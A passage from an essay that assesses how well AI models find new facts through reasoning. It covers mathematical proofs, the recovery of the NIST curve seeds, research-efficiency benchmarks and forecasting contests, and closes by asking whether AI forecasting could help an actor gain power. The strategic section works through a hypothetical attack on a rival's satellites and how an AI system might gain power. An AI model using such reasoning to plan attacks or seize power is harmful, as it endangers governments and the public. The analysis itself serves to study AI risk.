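The two results also can't show how much the samples helped, because they come from different models, authors and numbers of candidates. The nearest comparison is Qwen's 6% with ten labels and no samples, but that test used a different set of ten authors, and the choice of authors matters. Qwen reached 43.3% on one set of authors but at most 23.3% on the ten most prolific bloggers, even with samples. Gemma and Mixtral, the third model, never got above 16.6% on the authors with whom Qwen reached 43.3%.

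For the last row in the table, Qwen first turned each sample into a short description of the author's style, and the models then worked from the descriptions alone. The best score fell from 13 texts to 10. This would fit what Lee's argument suggests, that a sample holds information about style that a model can use but fails to put into words. The difference of three texts could also be chance, or it could arise because a sample reveals an author's favorite subjects as well as the style.

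A simpler method did better than any of the three models. It scored each text on 768 traits, such as whether the author uses simple language, and looked for the candidate with the most similar scores. It was right 56.6% of the time when it kept the two closest candidates and compared them again on selected traits. Habib and colleagues chose those settings after trying several, so the figure may be somewhat too high.

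Larger models may do much better. Habib and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4 with writing samples scored 84% on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 31% for GPT-3.5. However, the blog posts have been public for two decades, so GPT-4 might have seen some of them in training. A cleaner experiment would give a current model samples from people who have never published anything, then ask it which of them wrote a new text.

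### Orbits without gravity

A network can also learn a pattern well enough to predict with it and still miss the law behind it. Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it learned to predict where the planets would go next with great accuracy. They then tested whether it had picked up Newton's law of gravity, under which the force between two bodies is:

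force = G × mass of the first × mass of the second ÷ distance²

The gravitational constant, G, is the same in every solar system. The researchers took a network that predicted planets' positions and trained it a little further to give the force on a planet. They then used a program that searches for a simple formula to fit the network's answers. The formula it found made no physical sense, and repeating the process with other samples of solar systems produced different formulas. The network had apparently learned rules of thumb that worked for predicting positions, rather than a single law.

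The training task may explain why. A lone planet keeps retracing the same ellipse, so a network can predict its next position from the shape of the curve and the planet's speed along it, without representing a force. Kepler described planetary orbits in much this way decades before Newton explained them. Newton's law proved useful for other questions, such as the tides and the paths of comets, but training a network only to continue orbits does not reward it for learning to answer those.

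The result shows that accurate prediction, even on new examples, is weak evidence that a model has learned a rule it could use elsewhere. It doesn't show that a large language model would fail in the same way, because this network was small and trained only on orbits. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, wrote explicit rules for its games and tested them.

### Before relativity

A more ambitious test would train a language model only on text from before a certain year and then ask it to work out something discovered later. For example, a model trained on everything in print by 1900 could be tested on whether it can arrive at special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. The training text would not contain the theory, but it would contain Maxwell's equations and reports of failed attempts to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light.

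It is hard to keep the answer out of both the training data and the question. A scanned book from 1890 may include a modern preface, and a library may have recorded the wrong date for a later edition. Developers also usually train a model to hold a conversation using example dialogues, which can introduce modern ideas if a modern person or model writes them. A question that asks what follows if the speed of light is the same for every observer already contains one of Einstein's two starting assumptions. Researchers could look for leaks by asking about wars, inventions and people from after the cutoff, though a model might pass that check and still have been trained on a stray page of later physics.

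Failure would be just as hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1900 than today's models train on, so a model limited to it would probably be weaker at everything, including algebra. Its failure to find relativity might show only that it was bad at physics. To test this, researchers could train a second model of the same size on an equal amount of modern text that leaves out some other discovery, and compare how both do on ordinary physics problems. If the pre-1900 model could reliably solve the textbook problems of 1900 but didn't come close to relativity, lack of skill would be a less convincing explanation. But most physicists of 1900 could also solve those problems, and they didn't find relativity either.

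## What models have found that no training text recorded

Testing models on unsolved problems in mathematics avoids the difficulty of keeping later physics out of a model trained on old books, because no book contains a solution that nobody has found. AI models solved many such problems in 2026. In October, one also worked out a piece of history that the people involved had forgotten.

Some of these answers already followed from what people knew, and others did not. Someone locked in a room with pencil and paper could prove that there is no largest prime number, because the proof needs only logic and the definition of a prime. But logic alone can't settle whether it rained in Lagos last night, so that person would need some evidence from outside, such as a weather report.

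### A proof from known premises

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers, and Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that the hypothesis gives the tightest possible limit on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the standard estimate of that count is off by no more than about 1.1 million.

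In August 2026, Claude raised the share of the Riemann zeta function's nontrivial zeros that mathematicians could prove to be on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 other Claude agents do the vetting, while the people in charge did little more than tell it to keep going. The number theorist James Maynard saw no path from these approaches to the full Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic didn't expect one either.

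On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem, and part of that method rests on a simple fact about polynomials. If a polynomial of degree D has zeros at N points, and each zero counts at least m times, then:

N ≤ D ÷ m

A polynomial of degree 1,000 can have at most 100 tenfold zeros. Stepanov put an upper limit on the number of points on a curve by building a function that vanished many times over at each of them. But testing for repeated zeros involves taking derivatives, and whole numbers don't have derivatives, so Alpöge needed a substitute for repeated zeros.

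Alpöge says he mostly directed the work. He had planned to work on this problem since he was a student and had tried to learn every tool that might help. He saw how to combine two different ideas in a simplified setting, then guided the work to the matching setting for the real problem. This led him and Claude to chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, with each lift representing a further repetition of a zero. Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts for primes up to X, or a thousand lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge expects this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians and says Claude made tens of contributions like it. He hasn't mastered some of the mathematics in the later stages, and he released the proof before he fully understood it.

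This is one participant's account, and he works for the company that makes Claude. Nobody ran the project without him, so we can't tell whether Claude would have found the right setting alone.

Stored knowledge also mattered. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein is writing a guide to the proof that includes a census of the published results the proof uses (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Claude could have learned those results in training, but not the argument that joins them. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao said that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Very wide reading helps a system look for connections, but the system still has to work out whether they hold.

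Williams also mentions a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and had shared with other mathematicians months earlier. Mathematicians are still working through it. A privately shared draft is unlikely to have been in the training data, and the route Alpöge describes, with false starts and dated steps from October 6 onward, doesn't look like the recall of a finished argument.

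### What a computer can check

Alpöge published the proof only as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after confirming that the statement in Lean's standard library is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that every step is valid. Computers did most of this work, since only the first point needed human judgment, and experts had already vetted the statement.

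The checks also produced a complete list of the proof's assumptions. Rubinstein found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which are general principles of logic and mathematics, not measurements. In that sense, anyone who accepted the axioms already had everything needed for the answer except the derivation, and Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner would have needed no data to reach it.

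Alpöge and Claude took about six weeks to find the derivation. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker accepted the full proof in about 28 minutes.

A fast and reliable check makes very long reasoning possible. The proof came in 175,187 files. If a model wrote each file correctly 99.9% of the time and nothing caught its errors, about 175 files would be wrong, and one wrong file can invalidate a proof. Lean checks each step immediately, so a model can retry any step that fails. The proof's length is less impressive than it sounds, though, because within five days Luke Sernau, some colleagues at Anthropic and Claude had rewritten it in about 76,000 lines.

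The result is hard to reconcile with the view that models only apply regularities they have absorbed, but it is weaker evidence about questions outside mathematics. Williams suggests that the kind of intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields like math and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems there and still struggle to plan a wedding. Lean can't check a wedding plan for errors step by step, and much of what matters, such as which relatives aren't speaking to each other, can't be derived.

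### Where the seeds came from

The second discovery is about an event that could have happened differently. Many websites and devices prove their identity using elliptic curves whose equations the US standards agency NIST published in 2000. For each curve, a scrambling function called SHA-1 turns a 160-bit number, the "seed", into another number that fixes part of the equation. The National Security Agency supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from. Some people suspected that the agency had tried enormous numbers of seeds until one gave a curve with a weakness that only it knew about.

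Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) gives the best account people had of the curves' origins. Jerry Solinas of the NSA remembered scrambling a joke sentence, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Bob Reiter, who wrote the code, didn't remember the details either. Solinas died in early 2023. That year the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a reward for finding the wording. His *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* treated the problem as password cracking, in which people guess sentences, scramble them and look for a match.

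In October 2026, an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude. According to Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, the employee didn't mention the sentence theory, and Claude found the answer in under 30 minutes. The seeds came from drand48, a random number generator included with many operating systems, started from the computer's clock, and not from a scrambled sentence.

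The generator holds a number of 48 bits, called its state, and updates it by a fixed rule:

next state = (25,214,903,917 × state + 11) mod 2^48

"Mod 2^48" means keeping the remainder after division by 2^48. Each update yields one byte of output, and twenty bytes make a candidate seed. The output looks random, but anyone who knows one state can calculate every earlier and later one.

Human Coders News' *Claude retrouve l'origine des seeds des courbes NIST utilisées par ECDSA* (2026) describes how Claude recovered the generator's state from the seeds. Claude first noticed a signature of the generator in the high-order bits, then computed the state with LLL, an algorithm that can find small whole numbers satisfying a set of equations. One byte reveals about 8 of the state's 48 bits, but the generator's rule relates successive bytes. Twenty bytes provide 160 bits, and fixing the state uses 48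 of them, which leaves about 112 to test whether the generator is the right one.

Running the generator backward from there leads to the number that started it, which turned out to be a Unix timestamp, a count of the seconds since the beginning of 1970. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, lists the results:

| Curve | Clock reading that started the generator (UTC) | Which candidate became the seed |
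|---|---|---|
| P-192 | May 18, 1997, 14:45:34 | 139th |
| P-521 | August 8, 1997, 01:12:04 | 1,136th |
| P-256 | August 16, 1997, 01:52:34 | 1,842nd |
| P-384 | August 30, 1997, 14:50:08 | 2,688th |
| P-224 | April 3, 1998, 12:52:07 | 7,026th |

Most candidates failed because they didn't give a valid curve, so the program moved on to the next twenty bytes.

Valsorda checked the claim with a separate program, which reproduces the published seeds by starting the generator at each of these times and testing the candidates in order.

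### Why the match is decisive

Trying many clock times would almost certainly not produce a matching seed by chance. Ten years contain about 316 million seconds, or 2^28, and the first 7,026 candidates for each second multiply that by about 2^13. The theory therefore allows about 2^41 different seeds out of 2^160 possible ones. The chance that an unrelated seed would be among them is about 1 in 2^119, or less than 1 in 10^35. Even if Claude had tried a million other generators first, the chance of a match would still be only about 1 in 2^99. The same generator also accounts for all five curves and five other published seeds.

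With the seeds, Claude could tell that it was right, but a model can't be that certain from a photo of a beach. Although o3 could list reasons for its guesses, it had no way to confirm them from the picture alone, and it sounded much the same when it was wrong.

Anyone who had guessed both the generator and the clock could also have tried every second of 1997 and 1998. That takes about 9 trillion updates, which a modern computer can do in a few hours. People didn't find the answer because they were testing the sentence theory, which was wrong but came from the man who should have known. Leaving that theory out of the question may have helped Claude, although it could easily have read about the theory in training.

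Here too, the model combined stored knowledge with reasoning. Programmers very often seed a standard random number generator from the clock, and a model trained on a great deal of code will have learned that, but no text connected the habit with these seeds.

The seeds had been in public documents for a quarter of a century, so the discovery needed no new observations. But it did depend on the seeds carrying a trace of how the NSA had made them. If Solinas had rolled dice, there would have been no pattern to find, however good the reasoner. If he really had scrambled a sentence, the seeds would show no sign of it, and even a superb reasoner would have had to guess sentences.

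Valsorda and the Anthropic team couldn't find out why the program accepted about twice as many seeds as NIST and the other standards body published. Valsorda's list contains 21 accepted seeds, of which 10 were published. Whether each seed was published gives at most one bit of evidence about the missing rule, so the list gives at most 21 bits, and many rules would fit. Valsorda suggests one possibility is a bug that gave the wrong answer half the time. The original code would settle the question if a copy turned up.

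Claude still found enough to answer the suspicion about the NSA. A known technique for planting a weak curve would have required about 70 bits of freedom in choosing the seed. Valsorda calculates that an agency free to pick any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, would have had barely 30 bits.

### Getting more from each experiment

When neither the premises nor the surviving records contain the answer, someone has to make new observations, though a better reasoner may need fewer of them. Suppose an engineer knows that exactly one of 1,000 components is faulty and can test any group of them at once. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average, while testing half of the remaining suspects each time takes ten. An engineer who knows from experience that the fault is almost always in one of eight particular components usually needs only three.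 But when all 1,000 are equally likely to be faulty and each test gives only a yes or no, no strategy can bring the average much below ten.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this kind of skill in AI research. They wrote eight new problems, on topics such as choosing training data and modeling human preferences, and kept them secret so that no model could have trained on the solutions. The model being tested describes an experiment in words. A second model, the same in every run, writes the code, runs it on a single chip and reports the result. The tested model then decides what to try next. It has up to 120 hours in total and can use the chip for up to 40 of them.

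Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. At least two experts attempted each problem, after being paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field, and the best attempt became the standard for that problem. They then compared how much chip time each side needed:

compute multiplier = expert's chip hours to reach a score ÷ model's chip hours to reach the same score

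The score used is the worse of the two final scores. If the expert did worse, finishing after 40 hours with a score the model passed after 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model did worse, finishing after 40 hours with a score the expert passed after 10, the multiplier is 0.25.

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, the highest of the 20 models. That is roughly like needing 17 hours of experiments to match what took the best expert 40. The estimate is imprecise because there were only eight problems, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Opus 5.5 refused one of the problems, but leaving it out for everyone hardly changed the model's result.

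The budget counted only experiments, so within the overall time limit a model could write any number of tokens between them. TasteVal therefore rewards a model for replacing experiments with thinking. It doesn't measure how much of the advantage came from reasoning about the latest results and how much from knowing more about what tends to work, like the engineer's knowledge of the eight components. The problems were new, but general methods for training models are widely described online. Jaffe and Sherburn ran nearly all the reasoning models at their highest effort setting. Running Opus 5.5 again at low effort would help separate the effect of reasoning from that of knowledge.

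Models have improved much faster at reducing the experiments they need than at getting better final results. The best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts', regardless of chip time, have doubled only about every 14.6 months. If the faster trend continued for another year, the multiplier would reach about 37, so a model would need a little over one hour of experiments to match the expert's 40 hours.

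It would still need that hour. Jaffe and Sherburn also deliberately chose problems with quick feedback and easily verified results, so a model could learn within hours that an idea was bad. An agricultural researcher who wants to know how a new wheat variety copes with drought may have to wait for a dry year, however well they choose the experiment.

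## What follows for strategic facts

Strategic facts differ widely in how much of them anyone can work out from a desk. Some resemble problems that AI models already solve, and others resemble the wheat researcher's drought. One way to sort them is by what someone would need in order to find them:

| What finding the fact requires | Example | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing a new instance of a well-documented pattern | A competitor is about to run out of cash | The company's accounts, or its collapse |
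| Deriving a consequence of known premises | A published cipher that a rival uses has a mathematical weakness | A calculation that breaks it |
| Finding a hidden fact that available data can confirm | The valley where a rival filmed a missile test | Satellite images of the same hills |
| Knowing about an unrecorded event or an untested response | How a government would react if a rival disabled all its satellites at once without killing anyone | Only the event itself |

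Thousands of companies have gone bankrupt, and many of them first paid suppliers late, offered unusual discounts and lost their finance director. A model trained on business news will have learned how common those signs are in failing companies and in healthy ones. It can then recognize the pattern in a company it has never read about.

A weakness in a published cipher follows from the cipher's definition, although deriving it might take years. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how far a model can get with that kind of problem. For the missile test, a model only has to suggest the right valley. The outline of the hills can then be checked against satellite images, just as the clock readings could be checked by whether they reproduced the NIST seeds.

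No archive records how a government would react to losing all its satellites in a bloodless attack. The government's leaders may not know either, and reasoning can't recover a decision that nobody has made. A past event, such as a promise two presidents made to each other on a walk, can be just as hard to discover if it left no trace.

A plan usually depends on several kinds of facts. To disable a rival's satellites, for example, someone would need to find a flaw in the control software, which probably resembles flaws in other programs. They would also need the satellites' future positions, which follow from their orbits, and the location of the backup control stations, which photos might reveal. Finally, they would have to predict how the rival would respond, and a model could be excellent at all the technical parts without reliably predicting that.

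### What a weak cue is worth

Suppose the planner of such an attack starts with even odds that the government would hold back, then learns that its defense minister once called satellites "replaceable" in a speech. Imagine that 60% of governments that would hold back have a minister who says such things, and so do 50% of governments that would retaliate. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 50, or 1.2, so:

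odds after the speech = 1 × 1.2 = 1.2

probability = 1.2 ÷ (1 + 1.2) ≈ 55%

With more thinking, the planner might correct a mistaken estimate of the ratio or think of another cue, but once the ratio is right, more thinking can't raise the 55% that the speech justifies.

Thinking can make the answer worse, though. Perhaps the minister is a former general who was speaking without notes, a week after a cabinet meeting on defense. A fluent writer can use such details to argue persuasively that the speech revealed a settled policy. If the argument convinces the planner that the ratio is 10, the probability becomes 10 ÷ 11, or 91%, although nobody has observed anything new.

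The mistake could lead to a large loss. Suppose the planner gains 1 unit from the attack if the government holds back and loses 4 if it retaliates. With a 91% chance that the government holds back, the planner's expected gain is 0.55 units. With the 55% chance that the evidence supports, the planner's expected loss is 1.25 units.

The percentages here are invented. As with the trucks at a rival's depot, a real planner would have no past cases to count.

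### The optimistic inference

Some people find limits like these reassuring. If models do so well with photos and paragraphs because of dense training data, they should have no such advantage over people where data are thin, as they often are in a contest between governments or companies. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment, a firm that sells forecasts by people with excellent track records, makes a version of this argument in the firm's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. When data are sparse and conditions are changing, he says, "machines are backward looking by definition."

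Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reach a similar conclusion from a different argument. They expect AI to be transformative, as electricity and the internet were, but reject the idea that it is something like a separate, superintelligent species. In a passage quoted in full in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, they argue that AI can far surpass people at relatively few real-world tasks, as it does in chess. They think people are already close to the limit at many other tasks, where most of the remaining error comes from randomness in the events themselves. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams with simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

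In 2022, Barak and Edelman's *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* had already rejected the idea that AI would win by playing "3-dimensional chess" against humanity. They argue, among other things, that predictions are very hard. A long plan needs many of them. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance of going as expected, the whole plan has an 11% chance. A better forecaster who raises each step to 85% nearly doubles the plan's chance to 20%, but it will still probably fail. A planner who can adjust after each step will do better than either figure suggests.

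If a model lacks data, it may be able to get more, and until then a diplomat who has known the minister for years may predict better. But if the outcome is close to random, more data won't help, and people and models should do about equally well.

### Replies to the optimists

New situations have familiar parts. No government has lost all its satellites in a bloodless attack, but many have faced sabotage, blockades and humiliation shortly before an election. People have also written a lot about how officials protect their careers and how cabinets reach decisions. A model that has learned from this writing may estimate the likelihood ratio better than a planner who has read only about satellites. But such knowledge doesn't always transfer fully to new situations. The chess network that had never seen three white queens on a board still made legal moves there, but it chose weaker ones.

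An AI system, or a person using one, also doesn't have to answer the hardest questions to gain power. Software is very well documented, and someone who can read a rival's email doesn't need to infer the rival's plans from trucks at a depot. An actor can choose strategies that depend on facts it can find, or act to make the future more predictable. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) quotes Carissa Véliz, the author of a book on prediction and power, as saying that the only way to be certain where someone will be tomorrow "is to make them be there". The optimistic inference is weakest here, because stored knowledge of ordinary things may be enough to gain a great deal of power.

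Models can also collect their own evidence. Scott Alexander asked a FutureSearch system how likely it was that Americans would get half as many colds by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three helper agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes, at a cost of $8, it answered 7% and cited 212 sources. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how she read the question. Their agreement doesn't prove they are right, but few people would pay a human expert to spend days on such a question.

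Searching only finds what someone has recorded. A model could also suggest actions that would reveal unrecorded information, much as the best models in TasteVal chose informative experiments. For example, a government might stage a minor incident to see how a rival reacts. But the rival would learn something too, and might react differently next time.

The third reply is that weak cues add up. Imagine ten independent signs, each with the same percentages as the minister's speech. If all ten were present, the ratio would be 1.2^10, or about 6.2, and even odds would become 86%. But even a government that would hold back will typically show only about six of the ten. Each missing sign counts against it, with a ratio of 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8:

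1.2^6 × 0.8^4 ≈ 1.2

So ten such signs usually justify a probability of about 55%, the same as the one speech did. With a hundred signs, of which sixty are present, the ratio is about 7.5 and the probability is 88%. A system that can read hundreds of sources in minutes therefore has an advantage, as long as the signs are independent. If 212 articles repeat one press release, they count as one sign.

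### People against machines

Forecasting can test both sides of the question, because nobody can train a model on what will happen next month. Human forecasting has also been studied for decades. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting predictions from experts on politics and economics, and found that they did barely better than chance. He later identified a small group who did much better, and called them superforecasters.

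Tetlock is now president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a continuous test called ForecastBench. It starts from the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. The published figures fit this conversion to a scale on which higher is better:

index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

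Harford gives the scores as of autumn 2026:

| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| Someone who is always certain and always right | 100 |
| Typical superforecaster | 68.9 |
| Best specialized AI system | 68.8 |
| Ordinary person | 62.8 |
| Language model with no special tuning | Over 61 |
| Someone who always says 50% | 50 |

A forecaster who gave a probability of 68.9% to each event on a list would score 68.9 if all the events happened. Reaching that probability from even odds takes a likelihood ratio of about 2.2. The best people and machines therefore learn much more from their evidence than the planner learned from the speech, but they are still far from certainty.

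Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that LLMs would match human superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines forecasts from several models.

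However, the superforecasters in this comparison answered their questions in 2024, and the AI systems are answering different ones. The institute adjusts for difficulty but acknowledges that the adjustment grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment complains in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although research shows that teams do better. The firm has a commercial interest in the answer, but its complaint is reasonable.

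The forecasting website Metaculus avoids the problem by giving people and bots the same questions in the same season. Ten professional forecasters have three days for each question and can discuss it. A team of the ten best bots, chosen by their results on other questions, forecasts without seeing the professionals' answers. For a question whose answer turns out to be yes, the bots' score is:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

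A negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages:

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If every question had a yes-or-no answer, a score of −20 would mean that the bots typically gave the true outcome 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a score of −0.26 would mean 0.3% less. On the same scale, a planner who says 91% when the evidence supports 55% scores on average about 45 points lower per question than one who says 55%.

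The summer difference is far too small to be statistically significant. The four best individual forecasters were all people, but bots took four of the top ten places, up from one in the spring. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots also held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in August. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, partly because they seemed poor at producing new insights. The models' solutions to open problems in mathematics helped change that view.

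Reasoning effort mattered more here than it did with photos. In the spring season, Metaculus ran eight models in both a standard and a higher-reasoning version, with the same prompt. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the higher-reasoning version won all eight times. GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points against the other bots in Metaculus's own set with high reasoning, and 4.6 without it. The eight wins aren't fully independent, because all the pairs answered the same questions. A forecast involves weighing many facts against one another, and more thinking may help with that even when it can't improve any single fact.

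The evidence that searching helped was mixed. Bot makers told Metaculus that research quality was a bottleneck, but when Metaculus ran the older model DeepSeek-R1 with different search tools, one of the best tools was not clearly better than no research. Adding more bots to a team helped only up to a point. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the team of ten, because the weaker bots diluted the better ones' forecasts.

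These results count against the view that models can't forecast well because they look backward. They are compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, describes the forecasting and persuasion predictions as already falsified or soon to be. A draw in the summer season doesn't falsify the forecasting prediction, but the bots will soon be ahead if they keep improving at the same rate.

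### How much room is left

Daniel Reeves thinks prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, may not get far ahead of simple statistical models. A 2010 study he coauthored found that the markets were only 3% to 6% more accurate than such models at predicting sports results and film earnings. The remaining error might be irreducible chance. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that sports leagues work hard to keep their games unpredictable, using salary caps and draft systems to even out the teams. On Metaculus, where most questions are geopolitical, professionals beat always forecasting 50% by about three times as much as the sports markets did.

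Alexander then makes three rough guesses about the best forecaster that could exist. One assumes that today's best forecasters fall about as far short of the ideal as the best human chess players fall short of perfect play. For each guess, he imagines an event that skilled people give a 50% chance and that will happen. The ideal forecaster would on average give it 54%, 56% or 62%, depending on the guess. These figures correspond to likelihood ratios of about 1.2, 1.3 and 1.6, so under the lowest guess, perfect forecasting would shift the odds about as much as one speech by a defense minister.

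Alexander based these figures on back-of-the-envelope calculations, some of them made with AI help. Even a small edge can be valuable to someone who uses it often. A gambler who wins 54% of even bets has about a 76% chance of being ahead after 100 bets, and more than a 99% chance after 1,000. One startup founder told Alexander that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Alexander credits speed and diligence as well as accuracy, because a bot can look for mispriced bets in hundreds of markets a week. A company that makes thousands of purchases or loans could profit from the same small edge, but someone planning a single surprise attack could use it only once.

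### Does the gap widen on unprecedented events?

ForecastBench allows a rough comparison because it has two types of question. It generates "dataset questions" automatically from records such as share prices and economic statistics. It takes "market questions", which often concern one-off events, from forecasting sites and prediction markets. If thin data hold models back, superforecasters should do better relative to models on the market questions.

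In April 2026, superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions, compared with 75.8 for the nearest AI system. The gap was much smaller on dataset questions, and AI systems closed it in May. By July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions too, so any advantage people had on one-off events lasted only about two months longer than on dataset questions.

However, some market questions aren't about anything new. Good Judgment points out that they include whether Messi will score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. The systems may also be borrowing human judgment. When ForecastBench showed GPT-4.5 the current market prices, the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 forecasters' results with the prices ForecastBench gave them. After allowing for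 the number of tests, none of the forecasters, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters, had demonstrably beaten the price.

The Financial Times found something similar when it tested an AI system on decisions by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The system did no worse than the market, but by its own account it relied heavily on market prices. According to Good Judgment, superforecasters were certain of a rate cut in September 2025, while the market-implied probability was in the low 90s percent and the AI's forecast was below 90%. One correct call is weak evidence that superforecasters do better. Still, an AI has no market price to copy when nobody is betting on a government's private intentions.

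AI progress is itself a change with few precedents, and skilled forecasters have predicted it badly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, while AI experts did better but were still too cautious. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI forecasters also underestimated progress. In the summer, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics, such as the Riemann hypothesis, before the end of the year.

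Events that a good forecaster gives a 5% chance will happen about one time in twenty, so one miss is weak evidence of a flaw. Repeated misses in the same direction are stronger evidence, and they may come from a habit that usually works. Metaculus prompts its own bots with a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, "since the world changes slowly most of the time." About two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions in the spring season resolved to no, so the advice is sensible for ordinary questions, but it leads forecasters to underestimate change when something unprecedented is under way.

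Knowledge of a field doesn't solve the problem in every area. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier set of predictions about AI. Most of the technical forecasts had held up, including that chatbots would turn into agents, but most of the political and geopolitical ones had not. A person wrote those predictions, so they can't show that people have an advantage over models, but they suggest that political responses to new technology are hard for anyone to predict. Poor AI performance on such questions isn't enough to support the optimistic inference, because people may do just as badly.

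The clearest weakness specific to AI is in answering conditional questions. Someone choosing a strategy needs to answer such questions to work out how a rival would respond to a certain move. About a year before Alexander's essay, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted thought the systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters.

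A strategist needs to know what an action would cause, and even a good answer to a conditional question may not show that. Suppose wars often follow when governments expel a rival's diplomats. That could be because expulsions anger the rival, or because governments expel diplomats when a war is already likely. In the second case, expelling them might not affect the chance of war. Alexander suggests that an AI system could separate the two explanations by forecasting many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person to work through but not for a machine.

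It is hard to test how well any of this works for very strange events. Alexander asked two AI systems how likely the US and China were to sign a treaty slowing AI, with cryptographic checks on data centers. FutureSearch's system estimated 1% and Preseen's 2.2%. Alexander, whose own movement was putting money and effort into such a treaty, set the estimates aside on the grounds that the question was probably outside what the systems were good at. Events won't easily settle whether he was right. If no treaty is signed, that will favor FutureSearch's forecast over Preseen's by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.01.

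The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game modeled on Civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game, change a single decision and replay from that point many times to see what the decision causes and how often. But the game's built-in opponents follow programmed rules, so a model that predicts them well could still misjudge a cabinet that hasn't yet decided what to do.
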